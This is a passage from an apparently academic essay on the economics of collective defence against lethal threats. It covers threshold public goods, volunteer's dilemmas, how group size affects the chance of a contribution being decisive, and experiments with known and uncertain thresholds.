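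Brooks finds similar problems with other standard examples. A wartime convoy supposedly moves at the speed of its slowest ship, but Atlantic convoys left ships with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the ocean alone, relying on her speed. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing. Brooks goes too far in dismissing the chain bridge example on the grounds that nobody built bridges from chains. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel bars, and it collapsed in 1967 when one bar broke, killing 46 people.

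The private dike is the most important of these objections for free-riding. Like someone with a private shelter, an owner who can protect his own land has the ordinary reasons to fear that his payment will be wasted. If the common dike must still include his stretch of coast, his neighbours' lives depend on his contribution even though he can survive without the common dike.

*Flooding and the weak link game* describes a similar case without a wall, a stream in a British valley that floods unless landowners clear the debris from it. A blockage floods the land upstream and can spare the land below, so the landowners who are flooded are not always the ones who failed to clear their stretch.

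### If the defence needs some of the group

Palfrey and Rosenthal found that any set of exactly as many contributors as the defence needs is an equilibrium, so there can be a great many equilibria. If a defence needs 51 people out of 101, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ ways to choose them. Each chosen person will pay, because the defence fails without her, and each of the other 50 can safely keep her money. Everyone prefers any of these outcomes to death, but each person most prefers those in which she does not pay.

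Even more outcomes are possible if people can choose how much to give, a case that the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed in 1989. In a collective-risk game, contributions that exactly meet the target can be an equilibrium even if players share the cost very unfairly, as Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*. If death is certain without the defence, nobody will give more than *V*, but one person might still give nearly everything she owns while the others give a few dollars each.

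Game theorists sometimes try to narrow the possible outcomes by ruling out strategies that no sensible player would use. In theory, contributors should then reach an outcome in the core, meaning one that no subgroup could improve on by acting separately. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee tested this prediction in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, using a good that came in several units, and found that players did not consistently reach such outcomes.

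With so many equilibria, Sally can gain by persuading the others that she will not pay, since they must then find all 51 contributors among themselves. Simply telling them is not enough, because they know that if they fall one short, she would rather pay $1,000 than die. According to *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a commitment works only if it is credible and the other side knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union's doomsday device is credible because nobody can switch it off, but it does not deter anyone because the Soviets activate it before announcing it.

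Sally could meet both conditions by spending her money in front of everyone. Up to 50 people can safely do this. If a 51st does, only 50 possible contributors remain and everyone dies.

People can also shift the burden by waiting. Suppose Bob and Sally have $100 each and will die unless they pay $100 between them by tomorrow night. Neither can pay more than $50 a day. If Bob pays $50 today and Sally pays nothing, either could pay the remaining $50 tomorrow, so Sally may hold out in the hope that Bob will pay it. But if Bob also pays nothing today, each must pay $50 tomorrow or both will die. Waiting protects Bob from paying more than half, because he can no longer pay more than $50 before the deadline.

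Hilbe and colleagues describe the same logic in games with more rounds. If the target requires everyone to give half their money, players who reason backwards from the end will give nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second.

Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations in which strategies that earned more became more common. In a version with two players and two rounds, contributions were twice as likely in the second round as in the first when loss was certain. Contributions also tended to come late in larger games, although some players always contributed early. The researchers explain that early contributions encourage conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect enough others to do so. Once most players cooperate, those who contribute late do better, because others have less chance to exploit them.

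Even so, several rounds made success more likely. Thomas Schelling had suggested why in 1960. Two parties who have each agreed to give a million dollars may both be afraid to go first, but paying in small instalments lets each test the other's good faith without risking much money. In the simulations, more rounds helped larger groups in particular, although some groups still failed with 12 rounds and a risk of loss close to 100%.

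People in an experiment delayed less than the simulated players did. The model also treats a late contribution as just as useful as an early one. That may be roughly true for neighbours piling up sandbags as a river rises, one of the paper's examples. But if a defence takes years to build, a group that waits to see who will contribute may run out of time even if everyone contributes in the end.

### If one contributor is enough

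Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which a single volunteer can provide a good for the whole group. Everyone who volunteers makes the sacrifice, even if someone else has volunteered too, and if nobody does, everyone loses. It is the game of chicken with any number of players. According to *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, many problems that researchers usually model as prisoner's dilemmas are better described as volunteer's dilemmas, in which a certain number of people must act.

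Any one person volunteering while the rest do nothing is an equilibrium. But if people can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, they have no way to settle on who it should be. *Let George Do It* notes that there is also exactly one equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. In it, each person volunteers with the same probability.

To find that probability, suppose that there are *n* people and that each abstains with probability *a*. If Sally volunteers, the defence succeeds and she gets *V* − *c*. If she abstains, she lives unless all *n* − 1 others abstain too, so she can expect *V*(1 − *a*ⁿ⁻¹). She will choose at random only if the two are equal, which means that

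*a*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*V*, so *a* = (*c*/*V*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The group fails if all *n* people abstain, and the probability of that is

*a*ⁿ = (*c*/*V*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

As in the two-person game of chicken, the certainty of death does not affect the formulas here, which are the same as for an ordinary good with the same *c* and *V*.

The next table gives results for groups of 2 and 1,000. In the first two rows, volunteering costs $1,000 and each person values her survival at $10 million. In the last two, the attempt always succeeds but the volunteer has a 50% chance of dying in it, so *c* is half of *V*.

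| Cost of volunteering | Group size | Chance that each person abstains | Chance that everyone abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2 | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 99.08% | About 1 in 10,100 |
| A 50% risk of death | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| A 50% risk of death | 1,000 | 99.93% | Almost 50% |

When volunteering costs $1,000, about nine people in the group of 1,000 volunteer on average. The group is still nearly 10,000 times as likely to fail as the pair.

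The other 999 people do not make Sally any better off. Since she is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining, her expected payoff is *V* − *c*, the same as if she paid for the defence herself. In the pair, almost all of the $1,000 she loses on average is money that she pays. In the group of 1,000, she pays only about $9 on average, but her risk of death is equivalent to losing another $991, even though any one of the 1,000 could remove everybody's risk for $1,000. Diekmann likewise finds that this equilibrium gives people very low payoffs.

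A group can avoid this waste if it has a way to pick a volunteer, such as a rota. Differences between people can also settle who volunteers. Hilbe and colleagues cite work by Jeroen Weesie on a version in which people can wait and some lose less by volunteering than others. The person who would lose least volunteers immediately, so the others don't need to.

Attitudes to uncertainty may matter too. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that some members dislike not knowing the odds (ambiguity aversion). The chance that somebody volunteers may then fall at first as the group grows, but it reaches 100% in larger groups because some people always volunteer while others never do. The figures in the table therefore describe a group of identical people who cannot coordinate, which is close to the worst case.

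### One member who gains by paying alone

Suppose 1,000 people will die without a defence that costs $50 million, and only one of them has that much money. The others can't save her, so *q* is zero and her payment is certain to be decisive. She should pay if her survival is worth more than $50 million to her. The other 999 then live without paying, and she can't punish them by withholding the money without killing herself. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to pay for all of it.

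In Varian's model, where people choose how much effort to make, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work under both the summation and best-shot rules, and everyone else free-rides. That person may be the wrong one for the job, since someone else might have a lower cost of effort but care less about the result.

If there are two rich members instead of one, they are in a game of chicken, and who acts first can decide who pays. Varian shows that if they value the defence about equally, the first mover can refuse to contribute and leave the other to pay. If the first mover values it much more, she may prefer to pay, because the other would build only a weak defence. A group that wants the strongest defence should therefore make the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first, because that person will contribute nothing and the one with more to gain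 will have to pay.

The number of contributors a defence needs can depend on who they are. An asteroid mission funded by $100 donations may need ten million donors. For governments, the mission is closer to a best-shot good, since one successful interception protects everyone. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, 2015) points out that rich countries have the most to lose economically from an impact and can afford to act alone. If so, we may learn little about whether anyone will pay for the mission from an individual's reasons for keeping her $100.

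### Who pays in experiments

Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes the best-shot game. One player chose a contribution, and the second saw it before choosing his own. The larger contribution set the benefit that both received:

| Larger contribution | Benefit to each player | What is left for a player who paid it |
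|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

If the first player gives nothing, the second does best by giving $3.28, which leaves him $0.42. If the first player gives anything, the second does best by giving nothing. A selfish first player should therefore give nothing and collect $3.70, which is roughly what Harrison and Hirshleifer found. They did not tell players what their partners would earn, but the players could work it out because they alternated between going first and second.

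The results strongly supported the theory's predictions under all three rules when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards what *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* calls the theoretical ideal. According to Econ Focus, people gave more under every rule than simple theory predicted.

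In 1992, Prasnikar and Roth repeated the best-shot game but kept each player in the same position for all ten rounds. When players knew that both faced the same payoffs, no first mover contributed in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, most pairs still ended up with one player giving $3.28 and the other nothing, but the first mover paid in more than half of those cases. People can deliberately shift the burden only if they know what the others stand to lose, and *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* suggests that these first movers had no way to learn that the second mover would have paid if they had not.

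The players in these experiments risked a few dollars. But certain death does not change the incentives when one contribution is enough, so these results probably apply to lethal threats better than the weakest-link results do.

*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) examines when people accept such an unequal division. In the experiment, 126 students each played one of three two-person games for 14 rounds. In theory, one player in each game should pay for everything. In the last five rounds of the best-shot game, 61% of pairs reached this outcome, with the first mover giving nothing and the second paying. In the two games where contributions were added together, 17% of pairs reached it when they moved in turn and 1% when they moved at the same time. Most players in those games shared the cost more evenly. In the best-shot game, sharing was no use because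 the smaller contribution bought nothing. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to depart from a selfish but unequal outcome when a fairer alternative would also leave the worse-off player with more.

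## Group size and the chance of being decisive

Andreoni and colleagues' players each had one partner, while a defence against an asteroid might depend on millions of people. Olson is best known for arguing that groups of that size will fail. Runciman's *Why Not Eat an Eclair?* quotes a passage in which Olson imagines a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. The man lowers the river by an "imperceptible" amount, and the people he is trying to help would probably think him a crank. Olson thought such efforts were futile whether or not the person was selfish.

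An asteroid mission is a threshold public good, so a contribution to it usually changes nothing but very occasionally decides whether everyone lives. Bailing water is different because every pail removes the same tiny amount. Whether Olson's argument about group size holds for such a mission depends on how quickly the chance of being decisive falls as the group grows.

A person's chance of being decisive falls more slowly than one might expect as the group grows. Suppose a defence needs *m* contributors, a small share of the group, and people decide independently. The number who contribute typically varies by about √*m* either way, so the chance that exactly *m* − 1 others contribute, which would make the person decisive, is at most about 0.4/√*m*. That chance can be as high as 4% if the defence needs 100 contributors, and 0.4% if it needs 10,000.

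### How fast the required number can grow

In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) worked out what this means for groups of different sizes. In their model, a group of *n* people succeeds if at least *m* of them act, and success is worth *v* to each member. The cost of acting varies from person to person between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. Because *v* is less than 1, some people's costs exceed the benefit, and they will never willingly act. Anyone who acts in a group that fails still bears the cost, as with an ordinary good.

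A person in an unorganised group acts if his cost is less than *v* multiplied by his chance of being decisive. In a large group that chance is small, so only people whose cost is close to zero act. To succeed, the group needs a share *m*/*n* of its members to act. The share who act is roughly proportional to the chance of being decisive, which is at most on the order of 1/√*m*. The group can therefore succeed only if *m*/*n* is at most on the order of 1/√*m*, which means that *m* can be at most on the order of *n*^(2/3).

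Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if the required number of contributors rises more slowly than *n*^(2/3), where *n* is the group size, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of success approaches 100% as the group grows. If the required number rises faster, nobody contributes once the group exceeds a certain size. A group that becomes 1,000 times larger can therefore still succeed if it needs up to about 100 times as many contributors, but not if it needs 1,000 times as many.

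This supports Olson if the defence needs contributions from a fixed share of the population, even 1%, but counts against him if the number of contributors needed hardly depends on population size. An asteroid mission that needs ten million donations of $100 should therefore be easier to fund on a planet with more people.

The population might have to be very large, though. Suppose that the mission needs ten million people out of eight billion, that *v* is 0.8, and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person's chance of being decisive is then at most about 1 in 8,000, so only people with costs below about 0.0001 would act. That is about 800,000 people, far fewer than the mission needs. The population would have to reach about 100 billion before ten million people had costs that low.

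### Asking for volunteers first

An organisation can improve on this without forcing anyone to act. Battaglini and Palfrey describe a "volunteer-based organization", which first asks each member whether he is willing to act. If at least *m* say yes, it picks exactly *m* of them at random to act; otherwise it asks nobody to act.

Each person the organisation picks has a good reason to act. He knows that it has picked exactly *m* − 1 others, so if they all act, his own action decides whether the group succeeds. The temptation to free-ride comes earlier, when a person could say he is unwilling and hope that enough others volunteer. If exactly *m* − 1 others volunteer, his refusal makes the group fail.

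More people are willing to take part under this arrangement because nobody acts in a group that fails and no more people act than necessary. The certainty of death if the defence fails already provides part of this benefit, but people may still contribute when enough others already have.

In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, *v* is 0.8 and costs are spread evenly. A group of 200 needs about 18 people to act, and a group of 10,000 needs about 500. Groups of 200 or more never succeed without an organisation, but with one, even a group of 10,000 succeeds more than 20% of the time.

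The organisation still faces the same limit in the largest groups. If the required number of volunteers rises faster than *n*^(2/3), the probability of success still falls towards zero, although much more slowly. The organisation must attract people with substantial costs to get enough volunteers, and when it has only just enough, it will call on nearly all of them. Each volunteer therefore expects to bear most of his cost, while the chance that his answer decides the outcome shrinks as the group grows. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that no other voluntary scheme based on communication can avoid this limit, and conclude that societies of tens of millions need a government that can compel people to contribute.

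Giving people more time does not help either. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) let people see how many others have contributed before deciding whether to join them. The dividing line stays the same, and as the group grows it tends either to succeed immediately or not at all. People who see others hold back cannot tell whether those others are unwilling to contribute or are waiting for someone else to do it, and they may become so pessimistic that contributions stop. Extra rounds did help larger groups in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, but those players all lost the same amount by contributing and knew it.

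### When everyone would rather pay than die

These pessimistic results about organisations depend on some people's costs exceeding the benefit. That is realistic for a protest march, which many people would skip even if they knew that going would make it succeed. It is less realistic for a defence against certain death, because almost anyone would give up an affordable sum to stay alive.

In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey consider the case where *v* is at least as large as the highest cost. The organisation no longer needs to ask who is willing, and can pick the required *m* people by lottery. Every one of them will act, because each would rather bear the cost than let the group fail. The group therefore succeeds with certainty, whatever its size. An unorganised group still fails if *m* rises faster than *n*^(2/3), because its members have no way to settle who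 should act. An organisation that can only make recommendations could therefore be enough to save a very large group from a lethal threat.

The lottery leaves no margin for error because, as with Hirshleifer's landowners, everyone it picks must contribute for the group to survive. If it picks four billion people, a 99% chance of survival requires that each have at most about a one in 400 billion chance of failing to contribute. Picking extra people would provide a margin but bring back the temptation to free-ride.

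### From 10,000 people to eight billion

Suppose that an unorganised group of Sally's kind gets larger. Its defence needs half the group to contribute $1,000 each, and everyone values survival at $10 million and will certainly die if the defence fails. As before, in the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike and some people contribute, each person is indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so π/(*q* + π) equals *c*/*V*, or 1 in 10,000.

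Working out π exactly for a large group is laborious, but the number of contributors closely follows a bell curve. When each person contributes with a probability close to one half, the standard deviation of that number, σ, is about √*n*/2. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which the expected number of contributors exceeds the number needed, and let *S* be the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *z*. Then *S* is approximately the chance that the defence succeeds, which is also *q* + π, and

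π ≈ 0.399*e*^(−*z*²/2)/σ.

Putting these into the condition for indifference gives

0.399*e*^(−*z*²/2)/*S* = σ*c*/*V*.

For 10,000 people, σ is 50 and the right side is 0.005. The two sides are equal when *z* is about 2.96, so about 5,148 people contribute on average when the defence needs 5,000. The chance that everyone dies is the area of the bell curve beyond 2.96 standard deviations, which is about 0.15%.

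The next table gives results for larger groups. The last column shows the best the group could do in a symmetric equilibrium for an ordinary good with the same *c* and *V*.

| Group size | Each contributor pays | σ*c*/*V* | *z* | Chance of failure under certain death | Chance of failure with an ordinary good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 0.005 | 2.96 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 100 million | $1,000 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 30% | 100% |
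| 8 billion | $1,000 | 4.47 | −4.26 | 99.999% | 100% |
| 8 billion | $2.50 | 0.011 | 2.68 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With the ordinary good, contributions disappear abruptly once the group passes about 64 million people, because even the greatest possible chance of being decisive is then worth less than $1,000. When failure means certain death, contributions don't collapse abruptly, but the chance of failure still rises steadily as the group grows, passing 50% at about 255 million people.

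In the third row, the defence costs $4 trillion, and its members value it at 20,000 times as much. Almost half the world contributes, but on average the effort falls about 190,000 people short of the four billion it needs. If $1,000 would buy even two cents' worth of enjoyment before everyone died, each person would do better to keep the money, and nobody would contribute.

In the last row the group is just as large, but the defence costs only $10 billion, so each contributor pays $2.50 instead of $1,000 and the chance of failure falls to about 0.4%. The chance of failure depends on the contribution multiplied by the square root of group size, not on group size alone. If the total cost is fixed, each person's contribution falls faster than the square root rises, so a larger group is safer. For a $10 billion defence that needs half the group to contribute equally, the chance of failure is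 about 62% in a group of a million, where each contributor pays $20,000, and 4.5% in a group of 100 million, where each pays $200.

For a defence like this, the opposite of Olson's claim is true. Battaglini and Palfrey make the related point that if an organisation can divide the work finely enough, everyone will be willing to do a share, because someone who will not give a day to a cause may give an hour. They add that many tasks can't be divided so finely. Money can be, but collecting $2.50 from each of four billion people might well cost more than that per person.

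A more serious problem with the last row is that it requires people to know each other's intentions more precisely than anyone could. On average, only about 120,000 more people contribute than the four billion needed, so each person must contribute with a probability of about 50.0015%. If the probability were actually 49.99%, the defence would almost certainly fail.

Suppose instead that Sally thinks the share of people who will contribute is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The number of contributors could then be anything from 3.2 billion to 4.8 billion, and her chance of being decisive is about one in 1.6 billion. She values her survival at $10 million, so that chance is worth about 0.6 cents to her. Her $2.50 matters to her only if she survives, and she has about an even chance of surviving, so contributing costs her about $1.25 on average. If she cares only about herself,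 she should keep the money.

### Caring about other people

Sally may not care only about herself. Let α be the value she places on another person's survival, as a share of the value she places on her own. If her contribution is decisive, it saves everyone, so in the condition for contributing *V* becomes

*V* × (1 + α(*n* − 1)).

In the group of 101, Sally's stakes were eight times as high when she valued each of the others' lives at 7% of her own. In a world of eight billion people, she would get the same increase by valuing each stranger's life at less than a billionth of her own, or about a cent.

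Placing even a small value on strangers' survival is enough to change the results. When Sally is unsure whether 40% or 60% of people will contribute, she should give her $2.50 if she values each stranger's survival at 25 cents or more. If everyone in the $4 trillion example values each stranger's survival at $10, the chance of failure in the symmetric equilibrium falls from almost 100% to about one in 7,000.

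In *Correspondence* (1981), the philosopher Derek Parfit used this reasoning to defend voting. He took an estimate that one vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would benefit each of them by *b* on average, the expected benefit of a vote is 2*b*. Someone who cares about everyone equally therefore has reason to vote if *b* is more than half the burden of voting. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), Parfit counted ignoring small chances as one of the mistakes.

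*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that if nobody knows exactly how popular each candidate is, the chance that one vote decides the election is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. But the number of people who benefit grows with the electorate, so the expected benefit to others stays about the same, while the expected benefit to the voter alone shrinks towards zero. People who vote in a large election to affect the result must therefore be doing so mostly for the sake of others.

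Most writers on voting have drawn a different conclusion. According to *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014), the probability of deciding an ordinary large election is so low that a rational voter will not treat it as a major reason to vote. But whether such a low probability matters depends on the stakes. Parfit grants that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but observes that most of us do not think it irrational for a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million people.

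Parfit also provides a reply to Olson's man with the pail. A very small chance cannot plausibly be called no chance at all, even if an imperceptible benefit can plausibly be called no benefit, a claim Parfit thought mistaken. Olson's argument that unselfish people have no more reason to contribute than selfish ones may therefore hold for the flood, but not for a defence with a threshold.

The case for contributing to a shared defence is in one way stronger than the case for voting, because voters disagree about which candidate is better, while hardly anyone wants the asteroid to hit. But when few people vote, each vote is more likely to decide the result, and as Runciman points out, this gives people a reason to turn out before the number gets close to zero. A defence has no such safeguard, because it needs the same amount of money however few people contribute. When very few do, one more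 contribution is less likely to matter.

Caring about others also has no effect if the chance of being decisive is practically zero. If Sally is sure that at least 60% of people will contribute, she expects the defence to have at least 800 million more contributors than it needs. No realistic level of concern for strangers would then give her a reason to add $2.50. The argument from high stakes works only for people who are seriously unsure whether the defence will succeed.

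### Do people think about such chances?

The figures in the table show what self-interest could achieve under ideal conditions, and are not predictions of what people would do. Few people could estimate their chance of being decisive, and those who tried could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. They also could not learn the right answer from experience, since a group that fails to stop a lethal threat does not get another attempt.

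The political theorist Richard Tuck argued in *Free Riding* (2008) that people can have a reason to contribute without knowing their chance of being decisive. In an example that Runciman takes from the book, it takes six people to lift a lifeboat. Even if five are already on the beach when the sixth arrives, all six lift it, and each can regard himself as a cause. Tuck thinks that when ten million votes are enough to win an election, each of them likewise helps cause the victory, even if other voters were ready to take their place.

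On this view, a person should consider the chance that her contribution will be among those that bring about success, which is usually much larger than the chance that it will be decisive. In the group of 10,000, about 5,148 people contribute when the defence needs 5,000, so each contribution has about a 97% chance of being among those that bring about success. Tuck also thinks this explains why popular candidates attract even more votes once they look likely to win, since a vote for the winner is more likely to have helped cause a victory. By contrast, the condition for contributing implies that people have less reason to contribute once success looks likely.

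According to Amadae's review, *Richard Tuck, Free Riding*, Tuck claims that before Olson no one had fully considered that it might be irrational for people to work together when each clearly benefited. Tuck traces the idea to the economic theory of perfect competition, which treats each seller as too small to affect the market price. Amadae thinks Tuck raises serious doubts about the claim that individual contributions have no effect. However, Amadae thinks the book does not properly answer the separate prisoner's dilemma argument, in which a person can see that her contribution matters and still gain by withholding it.

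The philosopher Jason Brennan objects more directly in *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting* (2009). He imagines a man who wants a candidate to win and also wants to watch television. If the candidate will win without the man's vote, voting helps to cause the win, but staying at home gets him both the win and the television. Being one of the causes gives him a reason to vote only if he values being a cause for its own sake, and values it more than whatever else he could do with the time.

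Brennan is right about people who care only about the outcome. If Sally knows that the others will save her and has no interest in credit, the chance to share it is not worth $1,000 to her. But many people do want to have helped, and the smaller the contribution, the weaker that desire needs to be for them to contribute. In the group of 10,000, Sally would have to value having helped at about $1,030. When eight billion people share the cost of a $10 billion defence, she would have to value it at only slightly more than $2.50, which seems a small amount for helping to save the world.

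Even so, a single contribution might never be decisive in practice. Runciman observes that when an election is very close, the losing side demands recounts or goes to court. In 1997 a candidate won the British constituency of Winchester by two votes, a court annulled the result, and he won the new election by more than 20,000. Similarly, if a $10 billion appeal ended $2.50 short, somebody would surely make up the difference.

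But this only moves the threshold. If a rich donor will make up any shortfall of up to $1 million, the appeal succeeds once it comes within $1 million of its target, and the contribution that gets it there is decisive. If nobody knows how large a shortfall the donor would cover, each contribution near the threshold slightly raises the chance of success. Sally cannot tell which contribution will be enough, but it may still be hers.

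## When nobody knows how much is enough

In the cases so far, everyone has known how many contributions the defence needs, but real planners often don't. Engineers can't say exactly how hard a spacecraft must hit an asteroid of unknown density, and nobody knows in advance how high a river will rise.

A known threshold helps to keep people contributing because, when a group is one payment short, the next payment is certain to be decisive. If Sally knows that a defence needs 450,000 contributors and that exactly 449,999 others will pay, her payment will certainly decide the outcome. But if the defence is equally likely to need any number from 400,001 to 500,000, her payment decides the outcome only if the number is 450,000, a chance of one in 100,000.

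### How far into the range people will pay

Suppose a million people will die without this defence. As before, each contribution is $1,000 and each person values survival at $10 million, so *V*/*c* is 10,000. All 100,000 possible thresholds are equally likely. Suppose also that Sally knows how many others will pay, so the threshold is the only unknown.

If 405,000 others pay, her chance of being decisive is worth $100. Her $1,000 is useful to her only if she survives, which has about a 5% chance, so paying costs her about $50 on average and she should pay. If 420,000 others pay, the chance of being decisive is still worth $100, but her chance of surviving is now 20%, which raises the average cost to $200, so she should keep her money. Contributions stop at 410,000, where the two amounts are equal and the group has a 10% chance of surviving.

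The same calculation works for any range. Let *R* be the number of equally likely thresholds, and suppose that the others' contributions are enough for *j* of them. Then π is 1/*R* and *q* is *j*/*R*, and the condition for contributing under certain death becomes

*V*/*c* ≥ *j* + 1.

*R* cancels out, so however wide the range is, people will keep contributing until the number of contributors is 10,000 above the bottom of the range, and then stop. If the range is no wider than 10,000, they can reach the top and be safe.

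With an ordinary good, the condition is *V*/*R* ≥ *c*, so *R* can be at most 10,000. If *R* is larger, a contribution is not worth making at any point in the range, so nobody gives. The table shows the best outcome that self-interested people could sustain in each case.

| Number of possible thresholds (*R*) | Chance of success under certain death | Chance of success with an ordinary good |
|---|---|---|
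| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0 |

Certain death therefore makes the decline gradual instead of sudden, but a one in ten chance of survival is a poor result when safety is so cheap. If the million people could make a binding agreement, 500,000 of them would pay, at an average cost of $500 a head, and everyone would certainly live.

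Even the one in ten chance depends on money being almost worthless to people about to die. If a dollar kept in a failed group is worth a tenth as much as a dollar kept by a survivor, nobody in this example should pay. But a little concern for strangers solves the problem. If each person values each stranger's survival at about $90, contributions reach the top of the range.

### Barrett's argument about climate thresholds

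*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) analyses countries that must cut their emissions to avoid a climate catastrophe. If they know the threshold and the catastrophe would be bad enough, they are in an assurance game, and a treaty only has to set each country's share. In Barrett's phrase, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. If they don't know the threshold, a country that does slightly less than its share makes catastrophe only slightly more likely. It keeps the whole saving while all the countries bear the extra risk, so they are very likely to be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

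Barrett's example has 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units of emission cuts, or 30 each. A country that abandons its share saves about 421 and brings on the catastrophe, so it will do its share if the catastrophe would cost it more than that. Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 500 to 700. Complete safety requires 35 units from each country. Compared with ignoring the threshold, the countries as a group gain from paying for this if catastrophe would cost each of them at least 113. But a country that does one unit less saves 34 and adds only one in 200 to the risk. It will resist the temptation only if catastrophe would cost it at least 6,800. (Barrett's table gives 11,560, but the paper's own formula for each country's best choice gives the lower figure.)

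Barrett jokingly suggests that a doomsday machine would solve the problem by setting off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. The world would be more dangerous, but everyone would know which concentration to stay below.

### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this prediction on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

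When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. The other two failed because, in each, one student gave far less than promised. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought about 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it.

The students proposed and pledged slightly more when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known. But 82% of them then gave less than they had pledged, while with a known threshold 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. Pledges were apparently reliable only when people had a selfish reason to keep them.

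*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), varied the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the range is ten chips wide, each chip within it cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50; if the range is 20 chips wide, that falls to €0.75. Theory therefore predicts a dividing line at a width of 15.8 chips, which corresponds to *R* = *V*/*c* in the ordinary game. The first and last rows of the table are from the earlier experiment.

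| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip within the range | Average number of chips bought | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 150.9 | Eight safe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | Four safe, six with a 20% to 70% chance of loss |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | All certain to lose |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | All certain to lose |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | Nine certain to lose, one with a 93% chance of loss |

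When the range of possible thresholds was doubled in width from ten chips to 20, every group failed to reach the threshold. With a range of 140 to 160, the best group bought 139. Students still bought far more than the zero chips that theory predicts, but many bought only the cheap ones, which alone could not get a group past 100.

These payoffs are those of an ordinary good, since each chip a student bought left her worse off if her group failed. The abrupt collapse is expected under the ordinary condition, and it may exaggerate what would happen if failure meant certain death.

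*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that comes closer to that case. Players in groups of six had €40 each and could contribute over ten rounds. If their group's total fell short of a threshold, they lost 90% of whatever they had left. Ten groups played under each of three conditions. In the first, players knew that the threshold was €120. In the second, they knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. In the third, a student in another room had set the odds of each amount without knowing what they were for, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds. Economists call uncertainty risk when the odds are known and ambiguity when they are not.

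| What players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least €120 | Groups that gave at least €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The odds of each threshold | €101 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Only the range | €83 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With known odds, players who care only about their own average earnings should give no more than €40 in total, stopping part of the way into the range, as in the example with a million people. The groups gave two and a half times as much, close to the €100 that would have maximised their joint earnings. Even €100 gave a group only a 46% chance of success, but reaching the higher thresholds would have cost nearly all the money the players were trying to save.

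Dannenberg and colleagues attribute the extra giving to conditional cooperators, though players who strongly dislike risk could also sustain €100. Consistent with their explanation, groups that gave more in the first round also gave more later in both conditions with an uncertain threshold. Under ambiguity, 40% of players said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

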